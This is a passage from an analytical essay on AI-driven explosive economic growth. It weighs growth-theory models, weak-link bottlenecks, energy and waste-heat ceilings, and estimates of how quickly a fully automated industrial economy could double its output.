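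Any further growth has to come from technology, which depends on research. US figures compiled by Bloom, Jones and their colleagues imply that doubling research effort eventually multiplies *A* by 2^0.32, a rise of about 25 per cent. (The exponent is roughly 1/β, where β is 3 in Jones's model of a shrinking population.) Steady growth in technology therefore needs research effort that keeps growing. Since extra output no longer leads to extra people, growth doesn't speed itself up and depends on how fast the number of researchers rises.

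### The condition for acceleration

Suppose machines, including computers running AI, could do every job that people do. Buying more machines would then add labour, so labour would stop being a separate input. Output would become *A* × *K*^β, where *K* covers every kind of machine. β equals 1 under the replication argument, but it is lower if production also needs things that nobody can build, such as land.

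Now double the economy's capital and its research effort together. The extra capital multiplies output by 2^β, and better technology eventually multiplies it by 2^0.32. If the two exponents add up to more than 1, doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. The economy can then reinvest more than twice as much as before, so its next doubling takes less time. The condition for accelerating growth is therefore

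β + 0.32 > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derive this condition in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* and stress that an economy could easily meet it, since any β above 0.68 is enough. The table follows four fully automated economies that each initially grow at 5 per cent a year.

| β | β + 0.32 | Growth rate once output is 10 times larger | Growth rate once output is 100 times larger | Growth factor after 100 years |
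|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 4.1% | 3.4% | 64 |
| 0.68 | 1.00 | 5% | 5% | 150 |
| 0.78 | 1.10 | 6.2% | 7.6% | 790 |
| 1.00 | 1.32 | 8.7% | 15% | infinite after 82 years |

In the bottom row, the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.24, less than half the *B* of 0.55 that Roodman fitted to historical data. Even that economy takes nearly 70 years to reach explosive growth. The starting rate therefore matters as much as the exponents.

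### How fast an automated economy could start

Erdil and Besiroglu make a separate argument about the starting rate that assumes no new technology. In 2023 a dollar of hardware could do about 2 × 10^18 calculations a year. A best guess for the human brain is about 3 × 10^22 a year, so $15,000 of hardware would match one brain. If AI software used that hardware as efficiently as a brain does, a $15,000 machine could do an average American worker's job. It would earn back its cost within months, and its owner could buy another.

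They calculate that such an economy would grow by more than 30 per cent a year if an AI worker cost less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that people save. At $15,000 per worker, a saving rate of 20 per cent is enough, and Western countries have often saved that much. Delays of a few years in installing the machines lower the result only slightly.

The cost of the AI worker is the least certain number here. Growth in this model is inversely proportional to that cost raised to the power 0.7, so if an AI worker needed ten times as much hardware, the same saving rate would give growth of 6 per cent. But Erdil and Besiroglu hold hardware prices constant, which is cautious because prices have been falling for decades.

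This is also why automating ordinary production matters more than automating research. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic literature on full automation and found that machines able to reproduce themselves would sharply raise growth in nearly every model. Automating research speeds up this rise but may not be enough to cause it.

### Explosion and stagnation in the same theory

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving used this theory to judge whether explosive growth could happen by 2100. Davidson gave three reasons to take the possibility seriously. First, if AI systems replaced people in research and production, extra output would again lead to extra researchers. Second, models built to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century also tend to produce explosive growth once capital can replace labour. Third, growth has sped up before and nobody fully understands why.

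He also took seriously the objections that growth of 30 per cent is far outside the observed range, that no large part of any economy has grown that fast, and that a few tasks that resist automation could hold back the rest. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively put the chance at 30 per cent, given sufficiently advanced AI.

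Davidson also found stagnation highly plausible, because the slowdown Jones describes follows from the same theory unless machines take over research. The theory therefore permits the highest forecasts for the century and supports some of the lowest, and the outcome depends on how much human work machines can do.

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine counterarguments and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They count growth as explosive only if output exceeds its previous peak by 30 per cent within a year, which excludes a rebound after a disaster. They consider regulation one of the more serious obstacles, but a lasting slowdown would probably require governments around the world to keep cooperating while the cost of building AI fell. They complain that many of the other objections lack numbers. People who argue that energy or land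 will limit growth, for example, rarely work out whether the limit is 5 per cent a year or 50.

### Feedback between sectors

Full automation is a demanding assumption, but partial automation could be enough. Suppose machines take over a share *f* of the tasks people do in both production and research, and that extra work on one task can make up reasonably well for less work on another. Capital's exponent in production becomes 0.3 + 0.7*f*, and research adds 0.32*f*. The total reaches 1 when *f* is about 69 per cent.

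In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues get a far lower threshold by splitting the economy into sectors. Research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, as when better chips help people write better software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to research.

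*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, explains the four economists' result for general readers. If automation spreads equally across all sectors, machines need to take over only 13 per cent of tasks to cause explosive growth. Hardware explains much of the difference from 69 per cent, because automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

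Chip density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while the number of researchers needed to sustain that pace rose 18-fold. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with a roughly thirtyfold gain in density, compared with a 25 per cent gain in technology across the whole economy.

In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues matched to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. That result depends on the returns to chip research staying as high as they were under Moore's law, and on companies building factories fast enough.

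In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published an example of a condition under which output reaches infinity in finite time. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, acknowledges an error in their proof. The economist Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced a shorter one in December 2025. The condition is therefore proven, but economists disagree about whether its assumptions describe a real economy, especially the assumption that people can make up for a slow task by doing more of the others.

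### Weak links

Improving some tasks often can't make up for limits in others. A restaurant with infinitely fast dishwashers still needs a cook. In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although the rest of the shuttle was very well engineered. Economists call tasks like these weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

A simple formula captures the idea. Let each task's share be its share of spending at the start, and let *x* be how many times more of that task the economy now does. Then

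growth factor = 1 / (share₁ / *x*₁ + share₂ / *x*₂ + …)

In this case the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another, is one half. Jones gives the example of software, which makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. If its supply became infinite, its term would drop out and output would be multiplied by 1 / 0.98, a rise of about 2 per cent.

The table shows the result when machines do some share of tasks in unlimited quantity. Displaced workers who move to the remaining tasks raise output further.

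| Share of tasks done by machines without limit | Growth factor if displaced workers stay idle | Growth factor if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

These are one-time gains on top of ordinary growth. If machines took over half of all tasks by 2126, output would be four times larger than otherwise, which adds about 1.4 per cent a year to growth over the century. At 90 per cent the addition is 4.7 per cent a year, still far below explosive growth, and almost all of the potential gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

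William Baumol described the same effect in the 1960s. As some things become easier to make, their prices fall, and people spend a growing share of their money on everything else. Televisions have become cheap, while health care and child care have become expensive. Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that this can hold growth steady even when machines do nearly everything. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu, quotes Aghion, Jones and Jones's conclusion that the same considerations can "prevent explosive growth" when AI produces ideas.

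History offers some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites Jones's observation that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. Over the same half-century, the American economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that within individual tasks the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. This accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which accompanies a Princeton webinar. The estimates are preliminary, and the abstract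 of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave a gap of at least 5 points on a slightly different comparison.

Jones and Tonetti then ran their model forward and found that growth eventually explodes, but weak links delay the explosion by about 75 years. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that output in the model is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, which adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that large gains must wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links could make harm come sooner, which matters for the low end of the range too, because someone who breaks one link, for example by hacking the financial system, can damage the whole chain.

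In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor objects mainly to the pace of automation that Jones and Tonetti assume. In their fastest scenario, every automated task improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks machines will take over tasks sooner than the scenario allows.

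Past data can't settle this, because every past case of automation was partial, and weak links limit growth when automation is partial. If machines can never do some tasks, the middle rows of the table apply. If they can eventually do all of them, weak links only delay the explosion. A forecast to 2040 depends almost entirely on that delay. A forecast to 2126 depends on it much less, because a 75-year delay would end in 2101, leaving 25 years of the forecast period.

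### Harder ideas and fragile parameters

Critics also dispute the 0.32 figure. Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of American research halves about every 13 years, so research effort must double in that time to keep growth steady. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the condition for acceleration already accounts for this decline, but it assumes the same relation will hold when AI multiplies research effort thousands of times. The Foundation for American Innovation instead expects the return on extra research to fall towards zero, barring a major breakthrough.

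That would weaken the case but not remove it. If extra research added nothing, the condition would reduce to β > 1, which the replication argument doesn't meet because it gives β = 1. But growth would then hold at whatever rate the first wave of automation reached, and a steady 10 per cent a year would still multiply output about 14,000-fold in a century.

The Foundation's more pessimistic alternative comes from the economist Thomas Philippon, who argues that productivity grows by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that this amount changes only rarely, when a technology such as electricity spreads. If productivity grew by 2 per cent in the first year and by the same amount every year after that, it would triple in a century, while 2 per cent compound growth would multiply it by 7.2. If AI tripled the yearly amount from the start, productivity would grow sevenfold,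 so on this view even a very successful AI would only roughly match 2 per cent compound growth.

The Foundation's strongest objection is about what economists call a knife edge. Growth eventually fades away if the exponents add up to slightly less than 1, but output goes to infinity if they add up to slightly more. No economist can measure the exponents precisely enough to tell which outcome to expect, and estimates from today's economy may not hold in one a thousand times larger.

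This is a good reason to distrust predictions of a singularity, but it matters less for a bound on one century. In the table of fully automated economies, the economy just below the edge eventually stalls and the one just above it explodes, but over a hundred years they grow 64-fold and 790-fold, a factor of 12 apart. The starting rate makes a far bigger difference. An economy with exponents of 0.92 that started at 30 per cent a year would grow more than a millionfold in a century if it met no physical ceiling, even though its growth would slow from the first day.

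Land, minerals and other things that nobody can build are harder to account for. If the owners of natural resources earn 5 per cent of all income, β is about 0.95, well above 0.68. But if resources are a weak link, their share of income rises as everything else becomes plentiful. β then falls as the economy grows, so an economy could meet the condition at the start of a boom and stop meeting it later.

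The Foundation also argues that demand could limit growth, because people have only 24 hours a day in which to consume and somebody has to want all this output. This probably slows growth in consumption, but owners who had bought enough cars could still invest in factories, research or rockets, all of which count as output in national accounts. The Foundation expects AI to speed up growth dramatically but temporarily, and finds it hard to imagine growth of 30 per cent a year lasting long.

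### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably fit a century of progress in technology, not output, into less than a decade. They measure the century at the past rate of progress, so the decade would bring whatever the world would otherwise have invented by 2125.

They argue that the world's total research effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year, will start to grow at close to AI's rate once AI's share rivals that of people. While AI does a small share of all research, its growth barely affects the total. The cognitive work done by AI systems has been growing more than 500 times faster than that done by people. The computation used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about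 threefold a year. Improvements made after the main training run add perhaps another threefold.

In the version of the research equation where doubling effort doubles the speed of progress, total progress depends on the total effort of people and machines. Over a century, effort growing at 5 per cent a year adds up to about 2,700 years of research at today's level. Suppose AI's effort equals that of all today's researchers at the start of the decade. If it then doubles every year, it supplies about 1,500 years' worth by the end of the decade, and if it triples every year, about 54,000. Supplying enough effort is therefore not the hard part, provided AI reaches parity and keeps growing at even a modest fraction of its recent pace for several more years.

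The hard question is whether thinking can substitute for everything else that research needs. By the weak-links formula, if experiments and other slow steps make up a tenth of research and can't be sped up, unlimited thinking makes research at most ten times faster, just enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. If they make up a fifth, the limit is five times faster, and a century of progress takes two decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, faster in mathematics and computational biology than in particle physics or drug development. They also note that institutions run on human schedules. In the United States, a key meeting on the first COVID vaccine took place nearly a month after the trial results came out.

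A century of invention in a decade would not necessarily bring a century of growth. Output per person grew about 5.8-fold over the past hundred years. Even if people put every invention to use at once, fitting that increase into ten years would take growth of 19 per cent a year, well short of explosive growth. In practice they would take longer, because most inventions of the past century needed new factories, new wiring or new habits before they raised output.

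The claim also depends on whether AI research can keep accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain the acceleration on its own, at about 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip designs and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These are judgements backed by qualitative arguments, and they apply only after AI has automated AI research.

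### Where forecasters stood at the end of 2026

Well-informed forecasters also disagree about the software loop. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in a podcast episode published on 27 November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, sums up their main disagreement as the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts it at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50.

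Erdil attributes the gap to the idea that AI systems could improve themselves many times over with a fixed stock of computers and real-world data. He thinks there is too little evidence for high confidence. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over the whole process of AI research very soon, with 2027 slightly more likely than not, and expects AI's current weaknesses to disappear once it does.

Others are at least as bullish as Kokotajlo. Paul Christiano, who defended the hyperbolic reading of history against Garfinkel, told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that without a slowdown there was a one-in-three chance of AI able to overthrow a government within a year. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. By contrast, AI adds almost nothing to output by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's model, and the economists whom Karger and colleagues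 surveyed expect only modestly faster growth by mid-century.

Most of these people are forecasting different things. Kokotajlo and Christiano forecast what AI will be able to do, while Jones and Tonetti forecast measured output. A world could have AI better than any expert in 2029 and still grow at 4 per cent in 2035, if weak links and building times held it back. Erdil's own forecasts show the distinction, since his median date for full automation is 2040, more than a decade after the explosion to which he gives a one-in-five chance.

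Forecast dates have also moved a lot. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Besiroglu opens with a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". But 2028, 2040 and the 2050s all leave about seventy years or more before 2126, and seventy years of growth at 10 per cent would multiply output about 800-fold. A bound on the century therefore depends less on the forecast date than on whether some large share of work will always be impossible for machines, and on how fast people and machines can build.

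## Physical ceilings and the speed of building

Growth theory allows rates of 10 or 30 per cent a year if machines can do every kind of work, but it leaves out the energy such an economy would use, the heat it would give off and the time needed to build factories. The physical ceilings are far above ordinary forecasts, but a fast-growing economy could reach some of them within a few decades.

### How long until growth uses up the sunlight

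The world used about 186,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2024, an average of 21 terawatts (TW), or about 2,600 watts per person. A terawatt is a trillion watts, roughly the output of a thousand large power stations. Sunlight brings about 174,000 TW to the top of Earth's atmosphere, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^14 TW in all directions.

The physicist Tom Murphy calculated a more practical ceiling in Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011). About 30 per cent of sunlight is reflected back to space, land covers 28 per cent of the globe, and he assumes that solar panels turn 20 per cent of the light into electricity. Covering all land with panels would then supply about 7,000 TW but leave no room for farms.

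If energy use grows in step with output, the time until it reaches a ceiling is

years = ln(ceiling / present use) / ln(1 + growth rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table starts from 20 TW.

| Growth per year | Panels on all land (7,000 TW) | All sunlight reaching Earth (174,000 TW) | The Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 296 years | 458 years | 1,540 years |
| 3% | 198 years | 307 years | 1,030 years |
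| 10% | 61 years | 95 years | 321 years |
| 30% | 22 years | 35 years | 117 years |

Murphy chose a growth rate of 2.3 per cent a year because it gives tenfold growth each century and is lower than the 2.9 per cent a year that American energy use had averaged since 1650. Errors in the starting figure have little effect on the dates. If 20 TW is 10 per cent too low, the dates in the 2 per cent row move by only five years.

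In the bottom row, a century of 30 per cent annual growth multiplies energy use by about 250 billion, to 5 trillion TW. That is 1.3 per cent of the Sun's total output and 28 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Even perfect collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun would need about seven million times the area of Earth's surface.

### Waste heat

On Earth, heat sets a tighter limit than sunlight. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A moving car, for example, warms its brakes, its tyres and the air. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space, and the rate at which it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature.

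Waste heat today is about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface. Human influence on the climate, mostly through greenhouse gases, adds about 2.7 watts, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But waste heat grows with energy use. In an article from UC San Diego, Murphy calculates that if energy use grew 2.3 per cent a year, Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

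Earth absorbs about 122,000 TW of sunlight, and its average surface temperature is 288 kelvins (15°C). Water boils at 373 kelvins. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a boiling Earth would have to radiate (373/288)⁴, or about 2.8, times as much as now. The extra 220,000 TW would have to come from human energy use, which would reach that level in about 414 years if it grew at 2.3 per cent a year from 18 TW. Slower growth only delays this, to about 950 years at 1 per cent. Murphy uses this absurd result to show that energy growth must stop well before then, not to forecast a boiling Earth.

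People would object to the warming from waste heat long before it boiled the oceans. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, so 1.5°C of warming takes roughly 2 watts per square metre. Over the whole Earth, that is about 1,000 TW of waste heat, or 50 times present energy use. Energy use growing at 2 per cent a year would reach this level in 198 years, at 3 per cent in 132, at 10 per cent in 41 and at 30 per cent in 15.

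This heat limit depends on where the energy comes from. Sunlight that lands on a panel would mostly have warmed the ground anyway, so solar power adds little heat, except where dark panels cover bright sand. The limit applies to fossil fuels, nuclear power and any sunlight that people collect in space and beam down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an extreme case, in which fusion plants produce half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth and warm the planet by tens of degrees.

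MacAskill and Moorhouse are optimistic about solar power on the ground, writing in the same paper that the sunlight falling on less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could support a hundredfold rise in energy use. That figure counts the sunlight before panels convert it to electricity. With Murphy's panels, 2,000 TW would take nearly 30 per cent of all land. An electric economy would need somewhat less energy than today's, though, because today's loses much of its fuel's energy as heat in engines and power stations.

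Waste heat could end a burst of explosive economic growth without preventing it. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) concludes instead that explosive growth in AI cannot set off explosive economic growth, because thermodynamic constraints would tighten too quickly. The essay relies partly on the rebound effect, in which people use a machine more when it becomes more efficient, so total energy use rises anyway. The rebound effect is real, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because at 30 per cent growth the economy would be 50 times larger by the time its waste heat had warmed the planet by 1.5°C.

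*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post by a critic of the AI boom, applies the heat argument to data centres. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, or about 0.05 TW on average. If that grew by 30 per cent a year, data centres alone would reach 1,000 TW in about 38 years.

### The energy cost of a calculation

Computing also has a minimum energy cost. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

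*k* × *T* × ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly, because each logic gate discards its inputs after producing an output.

Present chips use far more energy than this minimum. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts by Coefficient Giving researcher Damon Binder on how fast an automated economy could grow, describes a current AI server that draws about 12 kilowatts and does about 3 × 10^16 simple calculations a second. Each calculation therefore uses about 4 × 10^-13 joules, enough to erase about 140 million bits at Landauer's minimum. If a calculation has to erase a few hundred bits, hardware could become several hundred thousand times more efficient before it reached the minimum. Reversible computers, which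 avoid erasing bits, could in principle go further, but only by running slowly.

Binder takes 10^15 calculations a second as a rough match for one human brain, though this could be a hundred times too high or too low. At today's efficiency, that much computing draws 400 watts, so 1,000 TW would run about 2.5 trillion brain-equivalents, or 300 for every person alive. Energy therefore allows an enormous but finite amount of machine thinking, even without better chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* argues that software, chip design and chip production are also limited. Progress goes to infinity in simple models of AI improving itself, but real progress in each of these areas would stop at some effective limit.

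### Whether value needs energy

All these ceilings limit energy use, so they limit output only if output needs energy. Over the past century, gross world product grew about 22-fold while energy use grew tenfold. The energy used per dollar of output has fallen by about 1.1 per cent a year in recent decades. At that rate, it would fall to about a third of its current level in a century.

Murphy expects such gains to run out. *Limits to Economic Growth* (2022), a blog post about his paper of the same name, repeats his example of lighting. Over 500 years, as people moved from candles to LEDs, the light from each unit of energy rose about a thousandfold. LEDs already turn about 30 per cent of their power into light, so only about a threefold gain remains. Similarly, Binder reports that the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, a ratio that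 has barely moved in decades.

Many economists reply that economic output measures what people value, so it can grow without more energy. A poet could earn more each year by writing better poems, without burning more fuel. The economist Noah Smith, who studied physics first, attacked Murphy's argument on Noahpinion, complaining that Murphy tries to show that every alternative energy source will fail.

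Murphy argues in *Can Economic Growth Last?* (Do the Math, 2011) that energy cannot become a negligible part of the economy. If energy use stayed flat while the rest of the economy kept growing, energy would take an ever smaller share of spending, until one person could buy the world's whole supply for a small sum, a price no seller would accept.

That shows something has to change, but not that growth must stop at a particular level. The outcome depends on how easily other things can replace energy, which is the weak-links question again. Suppose energy takes 8 per cent of all spending and is as hard to replace as a weak link in Jones's formula. If energy use never rose, output could grow at most 12.5-fold (1 / 0.08), however much everything else improved. Over a century, that would allow average growth of 2.6 per cent a year. If energy were easier to replace, the cap would be higher or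 might not exist.

The argument for a limit is very strong over much longer periods. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, extends 2 per cent growth for 8,200 years, which makes the economy 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy. Karnofsky concludes that growth at the present rate is temporary and must give way to stagnation, collapse or an explosion that quickly hits the limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same size within 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within 20.

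On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of *This Can't Go On* found the link between GDP and atoms obscure, and others objected that people can always create more value from the same matter. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky accepts that an economy could in principle reach that size, for example if one person had an experience with a market price of $10^85. But valuing something at 10^71 times the world's yearly output roughly means gladly accepting near-certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it.

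He then supposes, generously, that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a whole year of such seconds. At 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would pass even that total after about 9,150 years. He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this makes the date only about 120 years earlier. Karnofsky does not call this a proof, but he asks why anyone should expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last another hundred centuries.

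The argument does little to limit the next hundred years, because 2 per cent annual growth over a century requires only a sevenfold rise in output. If present growth were equally likely to end in any of the next 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in this one would be about 1.2 per cent. But the argument does undermine the idea that steady growth is the natural state of an economy, so a forecaster shouldn't treat departures from it as impossible.

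### How fast capital can copy itself

An economy far below its physical ceilings still has to build the power stations, mines and factories needed to reach them. The simplest limit on how fast it can build comes from its stock of capital.

Suppose that an economy reinvests a share *s* of its output, that each dollar of yearly output needs *v* dollars of capital, and that a share *d* of the capital wears out each year. New investment then adds *s*/*v* of the existing stock every year, and wear removes *d*, so

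growth of capital = *s*/*v* − *d*

The number *v* is called the capital-output ratio. For the present world economy, reasonable round numbers are a reinvested share of 25 per cent, a ratio of 3 and wear of 5 per cent a year. Capital then grows by 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 per cent a year, close to the growth of GWP over the past century. If the same economy reinvested all its output, its capital would grow by 1/3 − 0.05, or 28 per cent a year, and double every 2.8 years.

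The 28 per cent figure holds only if each new machine produces as much as the last, which requires enough workers to run it. If workers are scarce, returns to capital diminish and *v* rises. An economy that reinvests 25 per cent of its output stops growing when *v* reaches 5, because investment then only replaces worn-out capital. Reinvesting all output delays this until *v* reaches 20.

China came closest to the conditions for fast growth. It has invested more than 40 per cent of its output for about two decades. With the same ratio and wear, the formula gives growth of about 9 per cent a year, roughly what China achieved in its fastest years. Labour wasn't scarce for a long time because hundreds of millions of people were leaving farms for factories.

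The calculation also leaves out practical problems. People have to eat, so no society can reinvest everything for long. Some output, such as haircuts, can't be used to build machines. Supplies of land, ores and energy have to keep pace with growth, and a factory that takes two years to build produces nothing in the meantime.

### How quickly an automated industry could double

Several researchers have estimated the fastest an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such an economy could build more of everything it depends on, from mines to robots, without waiting for more workers. They think output could double every few years or even every few months, based on how quickly people now build factories and robots. They expect growth to start gradually because people would have to build the first capable robots.

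Binder tried to calculate the rate from official statistics. The United States publishes tables of how much steel, electricity, machinery and other inputs each of 398 industries uses to make its output. Binder combined these with data on each industry's equipment and how fast it wears out, then found the mix of industries that would copy itself fastest if it reinvested everything. Economists call the resulting speed the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

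In the fastest-growing mix, construction would make up about 20 per cent of output, up from 5 per cent today, and machinery 17 per cent, up from 1 per cent. Hardly anyone would build houses or shops. This shift explains why Binder's growth rates are much higher than the 28 per cent from the simple formula. His doubling time of 1.1 years with free labour corresponds to a capital-output ratio of about 1.5 instead of 3.

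Binder then added the costs that free labour leaves out. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Doubling time at present working hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining gets harder and clean power replaces fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
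| Building and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of replacing workers slows growth only modestly. Binder assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000, though present ones cost in the low hundreds of thousands, and does work worth about $260,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at present working hours rises from 1.2 years to 2.1.

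Delays in building new capital slow growth. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. With plants running day and night, the economy would double every 0.9 years if there were no delay, but every 1.5 years if structures took two years to become useful and equipment took six months. Oil is another constraint. Building enough capital for a fourfold expansion would use up most of the reserves, and a purely electric economy grows more slowly.

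According to Binder, today's economy could not reach these speeds at once, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines, and shifting the balance takes several years. Energy production doubles after a little over four years, and again after a little over two more, if everyone keeps their present standard of living, half of output goes into investment, and new capital takes about six months to become useful.

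Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, sums up the result as output doubling roughly every year with no further breakthroughs. The lack of breakthroughs refers only to production methods, and the result would still require robots far more capable than any that exist now and AI that can do everything people do.

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought the real bottleneck would be advanced chip factories, which are extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital required, but admitted that there could be a hidden bottleneck within one of the larger industries in the data. This is a serious weakness of the method, because an average for a whole industry can conceal a machine that only one company knows how to make. Another reader pointed out that the four hours of battery storage assumed in one of Binder's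 solar estimates would not keep a solar grid running, and Binder agreed.

The wider doubt is whether anyone would choose such growth. In an interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder argued that competition makes restraint unstable. Binder's series gives the example of two equal countries that could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 per year, doubling in about ten months. If one reinvested everything and the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as productive after two years. The person who reposted the interview on a forum commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had shown very little about how likely it is.

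### Energy payback and living things

Better technology could shorten these doubling times, so Binder also looked for a limit that would hold even with advanced engineering. He uses energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy that went into making it. A panel with a payback time of ten days supplies enough energy each day to make at most a tenth of a new panel, so a fleet of such panels needs at least a week to double.

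Current solar farms take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build panels to survive for decades outdoors. An economy that doubled every few months would not need panels that last that long. Binder designed a thin plastic solar film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay over crops, that would last one year. Even with wires to carry power 1,000 kilometres and batteries for the night, the whole system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days.

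When the calculation includes the factories that make the panels and the time needed to build them, the shortest doubling time is about 16 days. With transport delays of up to twelve days at each step, it is still a month or less. This is close to the doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks that Hanson projected from history for a new growth mode. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since the two methods have nothing in common.

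The estimate depends on solar cells that no company makes at scale. Their design would use up present reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 TW and of tin at about 1,000 TW, although seawater holds more iodine and other designs could avoid caesium. Binder acknowledges that complicated goods such as chips and robots could also take much longer to reproduce than power systems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite living things as evidence that self-copying can go faster still. The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions. But algae cannot generate electricity, carry power over distances or form large rigid structures, so the comparison shows only that physics allows self-copying at such speeds. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss growth in stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots copy themselves,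 then machines assemble products atom by atom. They make a case for doubling times of about a week and discuss natural resources as a limit. Binder thinks that atom-by-atom machines could double their energy supply every several days if they did all their work locally, but not if they had to store power overnight and send it long distances. His 16-day limit therefore applies to one kind of technology, and a different process could be faster.

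### Why past transitions took decades

No large economy has come near these speeds, and new technologies have usually spread slowly. In the historian Vaclav Smil's reconstruction, coal supplied 5 per cent of the world's energy around 1840 and took about 60 years to reach half. Oil reached 5 per cent around 1915 and peaked at roughly two-fifths in the 1970s. *The 100x Problem*, a blog post about the energy needs of AI, puts the whole industrial revolution at 150 years.

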